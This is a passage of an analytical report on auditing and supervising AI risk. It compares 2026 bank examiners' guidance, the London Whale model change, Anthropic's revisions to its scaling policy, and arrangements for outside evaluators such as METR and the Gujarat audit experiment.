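The OCC says its framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI sets no expectations for banks, and banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank does not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk. If an AI agent approves a bad loan, the risk is still credit risk, so the bank can manage the loan alongside its other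 bad loans.

Banks are likely to study the framework even though it is not legally binding, because they typically comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A bank that expects an examiner to cover 16 components has good reason to prepare a file on each. In that case, the OCC may have written a new checklist despite its intentions, one that lacks the firm expectations that made the old one useful to auditors.

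The OCC plans to update the text regularly, which is easier with guidance than with a formal rule. An auditor who takes criteria from the text should record which version they used, because a bank could meet the November version but not a later one.

### The state examiners' guide

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the national organisation of state financial regulators, published its own guide in September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC. The guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The CSBS says its members supervise 79% of US banks and are also the primary regulators of nonbank financial companies. The guide extends to fintech companies, according to *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026).

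| | SR 26-2 | State guide | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Institutions | Mainly banks above $30 billion | State-supervised banks and fintech companies | Banks the OCC supervises, of any size |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Included | The main subject |
| Contents | Principles of model risk management | Questions, documents and risk tiers | 16 components and illustrative risk tiers |

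The difference in coverage matters because the OCC does not supervise state-chartered banks. If the fictional bank had a state charter, its loan agent would fall outside SR 26-2 because of the technology and outside the OCC's framework because of the charter. The state guide would apply to the bank and also to a non-bank fintech company that offered the same loans, so a lender could not avoid the guide's questions by giving up its banking licence.

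A list of questions and documents is more practical for an auditor than a set of principles, because the bank learns what evidence to keep. But the questions have no pass mark, so if an examiner asks how the bank monitors the agent's error rate and the bank replies that it rechecks 50 approvals a month, the examiner still has to decide whether 50 is enough.

### Critics of the federal approach

Some critics want legislation. State attorneys general warned Congress in September that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. A statute would bind banks, which guidance cannot do, but it would also be harder to correct. That is a serious drawback if the regulators are right about the speed of change.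 Congress could reduce the problem by legislating only a duty to test agents and report the results, and leaving the methods to the agencies.

Others object that examiners are losing the power to act on their judgement. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. The complaint concerned supervisory policy in general, but it exposes a problem in the case for judgement. An examiner who has no fixed standard to cite needs more freedom to criticise a bank. If regulators remove the standards and also restrict criticism, a bank can ignore a weakness until it becomes severe.

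The OCC has revised its policies on enforcement and on "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that examiners send to banks. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the agency may take enforcement action against a large bank over practices that would not lead to action against a community bank. It also made its policy on these criticisms public for the first time, which helps because a bank can now see when an examiner is supposed to object.

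Examiners' judgement can still be hard to check from outside. According to the OCC's speech, about 4% of the institutions it supervised had poor ratings for information technology in August 2024, but the share among large banks was 33%. The percentages don't show whether large banks had worse systems or examiners held them to a higher standard.

Practitioners complain that the gap leaves them without criteria. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that regulators did not specify what replaces the old expectations for generative and agentic AI, although examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges such systems. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms on technology, expects examiners to judge a bank with weak records by their own criteria instead of a published text. The worry is reasonable, even though a consultancy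 gains from nervous clients. For example, the bank's internal auditors could approve the loan agent's controls in March and learn in June that the examiner wanted a larger sample.

The American Banker article also notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit before their accounting scandals. It argues that controls that exist on paper may not be designed to challenge anyone. This supports the regulators at least as much as their critics, since requiring more committees would not have fixed the problem.

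Another concern, which Xiao reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (2026), is risk managers' warning that the United States is substituting internal auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence. If an examiner relies on the internal auditor's report, a bad finding has worse consequences for the bank, and managers have a stronger reason to press the auditor to soften it. The softened report would then give the examiner less reason to look further.

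### The duty that remains

The regulators answer that banks still have to operate safely and soundly and obey the law, whatever technology they use. Under SR 26-2, regulators can still act on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Stanley also argues that a bank still has to face the risks even without guidance. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

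This duty works better against large failures than against small ones. If 3% of the loan agent's approvals are wrong, the bank loses $300,000 a year more than it tolerates. For a bank with $30 billion in assets, that excess is 0.001% of assets. An examiner could hardly call the bank unsafe over that amount, even though the bank has broken its own limit and some borrowers have loans they cannot repay. The examiner could treat the breach as a sign of poor management, or find that the agent had broken a lending law. Otherwise, the examiner has little to act on under the general duty.

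An auditor needs criteria that detect the problem earlier, and the bank can take some of them from voluntary material. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) reports that the US Treasury issued an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services in February 2026, the first two of six planned resources. A shared lexicon would make it harder for a department to avoid scrutiny by calling its agent a "workflow tool". The bank still has to choose its own numbers, and it would benefit from showing them to its examiner before the audit starts. The examiner's approval would not bind a successor, but with a written record of the reasons, the next examiner could dispute them specifically.

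## Should the auditor judge the limit or only compliance with it?

Once the fictional bank has set its own limits, its auditor can check whether the bank kept to them, or can also ask whether they were sensible. Checking compliance alone is simpler but can miss large losses. Suppose the lending department had argued for an error rate of 1%, the lowest figure consistent with the validators' sample, and the board had approved a cap of 4,000 loans a year. The loan agent then approves 3,900. If the true error rate is 2%, each approval costs the bank $300 on average, so the expected loss is

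3,900 × $300 = $1,170,000

The bank has kept to its cap but should expect to lose almost twice the $600,000 that its board will tolerate. An auditor who only compared the count with the cap would report no problem.

An auditor who judges the limit risks taking over a decision that belongs to management. A lower cap reduces losses from wrong approvals but gives loan officers more work and makes good customers wait. An auditor who says the cap should be 1,550 has made that trade-off for the managers and will have to audit the same number next year. Auditors also have a reason to prefer tight limits, because people may blame them for a large loss but rarely for slow service.

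### Six tests of how a limit was set

A middle course is to audit the process that produced the limit. The auditor doesn't propose a number, but can report that management's number doesn't follow from management's own evidence. For the loan agent's cap, the auditor would ask:

- Who proposed the limit? If the lending department did, and its bonuses depend on volume, the other answers need closer checking.
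- What evidence supports the number? The auditor repeats the calculation from the validators' original files and checks that the sample resembles the loans the agent now handles.
- Who challenged it? The auditor looks for written objections, the replies to them, and any issue that was still open when the board approved the cap.
- Does it follow from the risk the board accepted? The auditor works out how much the bank would lose if the agent reached the cap, and compares the result with the board's tolerance.
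- Who may change it? This includes anyone who can change how the bank measures the agent's use or its errors, because a new measurement can loosen a limit without altering the number.
- Do changes cluster around breaches? The auditor puts the dates of all changes to the limit and its measurement beside the dates of breaches and near misses.

The auditor would find that the evidence doesn't support the cap of 4,000. The validators' best estimate was 2%, and the lending department would have to explain why it used half that.

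Simple arithmetic can help with the test for clustering. Suppose the bank had three breaches in a year and changed the cap or its measurement six times. The fortnights after the breaches cover six of the year's 52 weeks. If the changes had nothing to do with the breaches, the chance of four or more of the six changes falling in those weeks would be about 0.2%. The pattern may still be innocent, since a breach may expose a badly worded rule or a faulty model. The auditor should therefore check the direction of the changes. If nearly all loosen the limit or lower the measured risk, management has more to explain.

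The auditor still needs judgement to apply these tests. Two auditors could disagree about whether the validators' 400 cases are enough evidence for a cap. A limit can also pass every test and be too loose, for example if everyone involved overlooked the same kind of bad loan.

### The London Whale

In the London Whale case, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on its Chief Investment Office's trades in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The bank limited the office's risk partly by capping its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 20.

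The OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings, states that the office's trades raised its VaR above its limits in the first quarter of 2012. During the same period, the bank introduced a new VaR model that gave a much lower figure, but it kept the limits it had set under the old model. The office could then add more risk without continuing to exceed its VaR limits. The order also states that, as losses grew, the office breached other limits and the bank's control groups failed to intervene effectively.

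The bank had in effect loosened its limits by keeping the old ones when it changed the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is $100 million and the office's trades have a VaR of $120 million under the old model and $60 million under the new one. After the change, the office is no longer in breach and can enlarge its positions by two-thirds before it reaches the limit. Its VaR under the old model would then be $200 million, twice the limit. The bank would have had to cut the limit to $50 million to allow the same risk as before.

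The calculation also contained a mistake. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's own report partly blamed a spreadsheet formula that lowered the VaR. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an unsigned case study, says the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change of 10 is 9.5% of the average, 105, but only 4.8% of the sum, 210. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the mistake halved every measured change and made the market look calmer than it was. An auditor could have found it by recalculating one row.

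The bank formally approved the new model even though some issues were still open. Forensic Legibility argues that the approval process considered whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that the office proposing it was the one whose trades would look less risky. People later disputed whether the spreadsheet error was deliberate, but an auditor could have found that the control was weak without settling that question.

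Outsiders had little warning. MSCI, which sells risk analysis, noted that the office's average disclosed risk under the new model in the first quarter of 2012 was unchanged from the end of 2011. When pressed on the switch, chief executive Jamie Dimon replied that "there are constant changes and updates". Frequent changes are normal for risk models, but they make a harmful change harder to notice. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) reports that the bank used at least four formulas for these trades between January 2012 and April 2013.

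With hindsight, most of the six tests would have given an auditor reason to object:

| Test | What the auditor could have found | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | The office under the limit had proposed the new way of measuring its risk | Probably, but only if the auditor asked about the model as well as the limit |
| What evidence supports it? | The bank had set the limits using the old model; the new one contained a formula error | Yes |
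| Who challenged it? | The bank approved the model with issues still open | Probably, if the auditor asked why they had not delayed approval |
| Does it follow from the accepted risk? | The same limit now allowed much larger positions | Yes |
| Who may change it? | The model had formal approval | Not by itself |
| Do changes cluster around breaches? | The new model arrived in the same quarter as the breaches | It would have raised the question, though one change is not a pattern |

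The simplest check would have been to run both models on the same trades for a few weeks. The gap between their figures would have shown that the old limit no longer meant the same thing, even if nobody had found the spreadsheet error.

Auditing compliance could still have been useful in this case. The office broke its VaR limits before the model changed and other limits afterwards, and the loss would probably have been much smaller if managers had made it reduce its positions after the early breaches. But the breaches, the new model and much of the growth in positions came within about three months, so an annual audit could have applied all six tests perfectly and still been too late. The bank needed a rule that any change lowering the measured risk of an office in breach had to go to internal audit before it took effect.

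The OCC's remedies resemble the middle course. It ordered the bank's risk managers to ensure that limits adequately protected the bank, and to document the reasons for breaches and exceptions. Internal auditors had to have the skills to assess whether trading followed the bank's policy. The audit plan also had to ensure that someone dealt with any concerns the auditors raised about risk limits. For models, the OCC wanted less reliance on developers' assurances, reviewers with explicit authority to challenge developers, and auditable records of major changes.

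The bank's directors reached similar conclusions. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, lists the recommendations of a board committee that reviewed the losses. The committee wanted more systematic reports on how the bank set its significant limits and responded when staff exceeded them. It also wanted internal audit to hire people with risk expertise and to audit the risk management function more systematically. Later in 2013, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank or its parent a total of about $620 million. The OCC imposed a separate penalty, partly because the bank's internal audit was inadequate.

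### Thresholds that developers write and revise

Frontier developers also set limits for themselves. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. The developer usually writes the threshold, tests its own model against it and may revise it later.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions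 to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

The company's main argument was about its competitors. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. An executive quoted by Semafor added that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

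Critics can answer that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. If competition is a good enough reason to drop a commitment, outsiders cannot rely on the commitments that remain. People also disagree about what the company had promised. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier explanation that such commitments would have developers delay their work if necessary until safeguards were ready. The commenter concedes that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but finds it odd to read the commitment as lapsing whenever other developers continue.

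An auditor could have asked in 2024, before the dispute began, whether the pause applied regardless of what competitors did, and so made the company clarify the promise before anything depended on it.

The six tests work less well on capability thresholds than on the loan agent's cap. Anthropic wrote the thresholds and can change them, so it is clear who proposed them and who may revise them, but this is not reassuring. Evidence for a particular threshold is hard to find because there is no equivalent of the 400 past loans from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The auditor can at least ask how the company thinks a given ability would lead to harm, and whether outside experts tried to refute that reasoning.

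Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on external review of the company's risk reports, including the choice of reviewers and their access. An auditor would want to know whether reviewers may criticise the thresholds or only the company's account of how it met them. A reviewer limited to that account could approve every report even as the policy became steadily weaker.

The test of accepted risk raises the hardest problem. The fictional bank's board is mainly risking the bank's money, so an auditor can reasonably ask whether the cap matches the board's tolerance. If a frontier model helped someone cause a disaster, most of the victims would be strangers who had never accepted the risk. A threshold could match the AI company's directors' tolerance exactly and still be far too loose for everyone else.

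To test for clustering, the auditor can start with the dates of the revisions. Anthropic's changelog shows four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025. The company released version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it four times by 8 July, about once every five weeks. An auditor examining the whole of 2026 would therefore have at least six versions to apply. Frequent revision may mean only that the company is correcting unclear wording. To check, the auditor would compare each change with the company's internal test results at the time, including those for unreleased models. The company would need a very good explanation if it had moved a threshold shortly after a model came close to it.

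Anthropic makes some of this work easier by publishing marked-up comparisons with most revisions. Its version list has no comparison for 3.0, the largest change, so an auditor would have to compare that text with its predecessor by hand. Still, Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons that outsiders could dispute, whereas JPMorgan's investors saw only a VaR figure that had hardly changed.

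The auditor could also do the equivalent of running two VaR models side by side, by judging the developer's conduct against both the current policy and the one in force at the start of the year. Suppose the January version would have required a pause for a new model, but the July version allows the model to go ahead. The auditor can report that difference without deciding which version is better. An auditor who used only the July version would report full compliance, and readers would not learn that the developer had met its commitment by changing it. The comparison would be harder if the July version had replaced a precise trigger with flexible responses, because the auditor would first have to decide what that version required.

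### How far each view would go

Supporters of internal audit are closest to the middle course, since the 2011 US guidance already had internal auditors evaluate how banks set limits. An internal auditor can hear about a new VaR model before it goes into use, which an outside practitioner who arrives after year-end cannot. But the internal auditor has to be willing to tell the board that a profitable department's limit has no basis.

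Outside assurance mostly concerns compliance. A practitioner can reject a meaningless limit as an unsuitable criterion, but cannot replace it with a better one. An opinion that JPMorgan's office had stayed within its VaR limit in a particular week could have been accurate and still misled investors. To prevent this, the criteria should specify the method of measurement and require the organisation to disclose any change to it, with results under both the old and new methods.

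The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would go further and allow an auditor to call a developer's threshold too high. Without accepted standards for dangerous capabilities, however, the auditor's opinion could replace the developer's. The auditor would probably do more good by explaining what the threshold allows, for instance that a model just below it could save a skilled attacker several weeks of work. Lawmakers and the public could then decide whether to accept that.

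Examiners can judge both the limit and compliance with it, and they have the legal power to demand changes, as the OCC did at JPMorgan, so they are better placed than private auditors to reject a limit that a board has approved. But the OCC issued its order after the bank had lost the money, and its 2026 framework for AI sets no expectations. A bank may therefore rely on a limit for months before learning that its examiner considers it too loose.

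The middle course seems the best default for the loan agent's cap, because the bank bears most of the losses and its managers know the business. The argument for having an outsider judge the limit itself is much stronger for frontier developers' thresholds, because the people who set them would bear little of the harm.

Researchers could compare these approaches using the files on 60 real limits from several companies, including 30 that later allowed losses above the accepted level. After the researchers removed everything that revealed the outcome, separate teams of auditors would check compliance alone, apply the six tests, or judge the limits directly. Suppose the teams using the six tests flagged 20 of the bad limits and five of the good ones, while those judging directly flagged 24 bad and 15 good. Direct judgement would have caught four more bad limits but raised ten more false alarms.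 It would be worthwhile if missing a bad limit did more than two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. That may not be true of a cap on small loans, but it would almost certainly be true of a threshold meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Frontier developers have too few thresholds, and too short a history, for an experiment like this. More useful evidence would come from testing new models against old versions of each policy and recording which safeguards the developer would have had to add. Anthropic's argument about competitors also depends partly on facts that researchers could check, such as whether competitors slow down, carry on as before or take a developer's customers when it delays a release for safety reasons.

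## Who can audit independently and still see enough?

To judge a frontier developer's danger thresholds, an auditor has to see unreleased models, failed tests and the arguments that staff had before a release. The developer usually decides who sees this material and for how long, so the people who see the most tend to be those who depend most on the company. At the fictional bank, internal auditors can open any file on the loan agent, but the bank pays their salaries. An outside practitioner has income from other clients, but may spend only three weeks at the bank and see only what the contract covers.

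Long-term access can also weaken independence that was sound at the start. An auditor who works in the same office for two years makes friends there and may suggest improvements that become part of the next audit. The higher AI Assurance Levels require such long-term access.

### How independence fails

A remedy for one threat to independence may do nothing about another, so it helps to keep them apart:

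- Pay: the practitioner who audits the loan agent earns a large fee from the bank and expects to lose it after an adverse opinion.
- Selection: the bank asks three firms how they would count wrong approvals, then hires the most lenient. This can happen even if somebody else pays the fee.
- Career and social ties: the auditor hopes to work for the developer one day, or shares a flat with one of its engineers.
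- Reviewing one's own work: a firm that helped choose the agent's referral threshold last year tests that threshold this year.
- Control over publication: the auditor finds that 6% of approvals were wrong, but the contract lets the bank keep the report from investors.

Auditors can have conflicts of interest even when the company they audit doesn't pay them. Staff at a charity funded by donations can have close friends at the company, and a government bank examiner may want a job in banking.

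### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay and selection comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. For the plants in the study, the auditor was a private firm that the plant chose and paid.

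Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, some auditors were apparently not taking all the readings. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000.

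The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
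- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits, and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just inside it, where they were less likely to attract attention than very clean results. The new system cut the rate of false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

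In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the bonuses for accuracy helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do little if auditors could still win new clients by being known for leniency.

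### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Their finding that the old system failed is probably the most applicable to AI, since many AI auditors also work for clients who choose and pay them. Certificates, a limit on years of service and the threat of losing their licences did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest when their clients chose and paid them.

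Repeat checks would suit the loan agent well. Suppose a practitioner tests 149 approvals, finds three wrong and reports none. If another firm rechecks a random 30 of the 149, there is about an even chance that the sample includes at least one of the three. A practitioner who did this at five banks, each rechecked the same way, would have about a 97% chance of being exposed at least once.

This works because two competent people can check the same loan against the same rule. Tests of claims about frontier models are often harder to repeat. Two honest red teams may disagree about whether a safeguard would hold for a week, so a gap between their results is weak evidence that either lied. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter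 alongside access.

Random assignment would also be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the study's first year and where each visit to a plant took about a day. Few organisations can examine an unreleased frontier model, and a new auditor might need months to learn the developer's systems. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off, while a developer that faces no penalty might read an accurate report and change nothing.

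### METR at Anthropic, four assessors at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two frontier developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions, but that some of the evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can see that evidence and publish their conclusions about it. Six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, now have this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) covers evaluators from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

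Many details of METR's terms appear in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each assessor |
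| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| Changes to reports | Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |

METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed. This protection would be useful if, for example, an evaluator found that a developer had skipped a safety test on a model with a new design, and the developer removed the passage because it described the architecture. Readers would not learn about the test, but the evaluator could tell them that the redaction hid something important. "Confidential information" could be a much wider category, because a company can regard almost any internal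 result as confidential.

An evaluator can refuse a company that only requests a delay, but may find it difficult to do so if it hopes to keep its access. If major releases come about every 110 days, a 60-day delay would withhold the findings for more than half the time until the next release. A slow redaction review would have the same effect, so contracts of either kind need a deadline for the review.

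Non-public access gave reviewers more evidence for METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). They could draw on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report. They try to mark where their conclusions depend on this non-public evidence, which helps readers see how much they must take on trust.

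Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, but no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to trust the leading models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would come closer to the Gujarat system, especially if the fund also chose the evaluator.

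METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it may be able to withstand losing one company's goodwill. Whether the money makes it independent depends partly on who gave it. METR has had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but the incidents show why a developer might want evaluators to work on the developer's laptops.

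Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

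The October terms, which came a month later, answer part of this criticism because Anthropic gave up its veto. The social ties remain, however, and a company that cannot block a report can still decline to invite the evaluator back. Six staff together have about 470 working days between major releases. The sample plan from Gomez and colleagues allots a total of 280 days to cyber tests, output filters and incident response. That leaves about 190 days for everything else, including security against theft and the company's governance, which is too little to audit the whole company at every release.

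*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, says METR did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Outsiders who now treat METR's involvement as a full audit may be assuming more than METR would promise.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Developers would not choose or hire these evaluators, and could not end their access by declining to renew a contract. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for about five major releases at the recent pace.

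Government evaluation may be more practical for frontier AI than for most industries because there are few companies to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposal for federal oversight, notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that the agency's capacity limits how strong such oversight can be. An agency with all the legal powers it needs but only three specialists could still fall behind new model releases.

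Under another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, a federal centre with $100 million a year would run a system of audits by independent companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This could bring in more experts, but if developers chose and paid their auditors, they could look for lenient ones, as Gujarat's plants did.

Public employees can also grow too close to the firms they supervise. In Sanneh (2026), *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, raises concerns that the FDIC does not require case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Rotation is a sensible precaution, though a team evaluating a frontier AI company would lose some of its knowledge of the company with each change of evaluator.

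### Bank supervisors and internal auditors

In March 2026, Xiao reported a concern that US bank supervisors are relying on internal auditors. The supervisors have the power to examine banks themselves, but the concern arose as their agencies narrowed their work and cut staff.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners that once a bank's internal audit had confirmed that a problem they had criticised was fixed, they should not repeat the check unless internal audit was rated unsatisfactory. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, objected in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* that internal audit would "essentially displace" validation by examiners. He pointed to the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its examiners had sometimes relied on the companies' internal auditors when closing findings, and in 2018 its inspector general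 warned that this could impair their assessments.

The precedent is not exact. The inspector general complained that examiners could rely on internal audit without first concluding that it was reliable, whereas the Federal Reserve requires a satisfactory rating. The Federal Reserve's supervision chiefs also tightened the wording in April in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026). Examiners should now assess the internal auditors' validation before relying on it, and may do their own validation if internal audit has not validated the fix.

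Supporters of the policy can argue that the examiners' own checks were duplicative and slow. The Federal Reserve inspector general's report *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026) gives some evidence. Of six findings from reviews that compared several banks, examiners took several months to close five after the bank had submitted its evidence. The inspector general picked the cases by judgement, so they may not be typical, but several staff members also described frequent delays. During these delays, a problem that the bank's repair did not fix can go on causing harm.

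The same report shows a weakness in the new policy. Examiners review the effectiveness of a bank's internal audit about once every three years, so the rating they rely on would be 18 months old on average, and the head of audit might have left since. The Federal Reserve OIG suggests more frequent assessments.

A larger problem is that Guynn and Williams tell examiners not to test whether a fix lasts. Suppose an examiner criticises the fictional bank because lending managers can lower the loan agent's referral threshold without review. The bank adds an approval step, internal auditors confirm that it exists, and the examiner closes the finding. The auditors' check is evidence that the control is designed properly, but not that it keeps working. If managers are bypassing the step by autumn, the examiner can issue a new finding only after somebody notices.

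Another of their rules may reduce the pressure on internal auditors to soften their findings. If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally make a nonbinding observation instead of a formal criticism. This gives managers a reason to want internal auditors to find problems early, although they still have a reason to want the repair judged generously.

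### Testing the arrangements against each other

METR now works under both Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's, much as some of Gujarat's audit firms worked under two systems. Researchers could compare how long each company took to clear METR's drafts, how much it removed, and which later incidents METR had missed. But with only one company under each set of terms, they could not separate the effect of the terms from other differences between the companies.

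To isolate the effect of who picks and pays the evaluator, researchers could randomise claims instead of companies. For example, five developers could each submit 17 claims that a specialist can check, such as that customers are using the same model that passed the safety tests, and deliberately make some of them false. The developer would pick and pay the evaluator for a random half of the claims, and a common fund would do so for the rest. If evaluators wrongly approved 29% of claims in one group and 6% in the other, as in Gujarat, about 42 claims per group would normally be enough to detect the difference. The study would need more claims if those from the same developer tended to be right or wrong together.

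A test that compares levels of access for evaluators should count both the faults they find and the faults they can publish. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults in its safeguards and records. An embedded team finds 16 but can publish only eight after redactions, while a visiting team finds nine and publishes them all. The embedded team would help the developer's engineers more, but the public would learn slightly more from the visiting team. In that case, loosening the redaction rules might do more good than giving evaluators deeper access.

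For banks, the Federal Reserve could have examiners recheck 59 randomly chosen repairs six months after internal auditors approved them. If all 59 still worked, the failure rate would probably be no more than 5%, which would be a good answer to Barr. To do this, the Federal Reserve would have to make an exception to its rule against testing whether repairs last.

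## What past audits caught and missed

An audit does the most good when it finds a failing control before anyone gets hurt. Few studies measure how often audits do this. The best figures come from audits of company accounts in the United States, where auditors have worked under the same law for two decades.

### Restated accounts in the United States

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion. When a company later restates its accounts, correcting figures it has already published, researchers can check whether it had reported the weakness that allowed the error.

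Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, observe that the law had attracted attention largely for its cost rather than for how reliably the reports identify weaknesses. Their full study, Rice and Weber (2012), examined companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors the researchers could link to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness during the period when their accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. Companies were more likely to have reported it if their auditors had put in more effort, and less likely if they paid their auditors more for other services. These are correlations, but they fit the worry that auditors are lenient with lucrative clients. Large companies and clients of large audit firms were also less likely to have reported a weakness, so hiring a well-known auditor did not guarantee that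 weaknesses would be reported.

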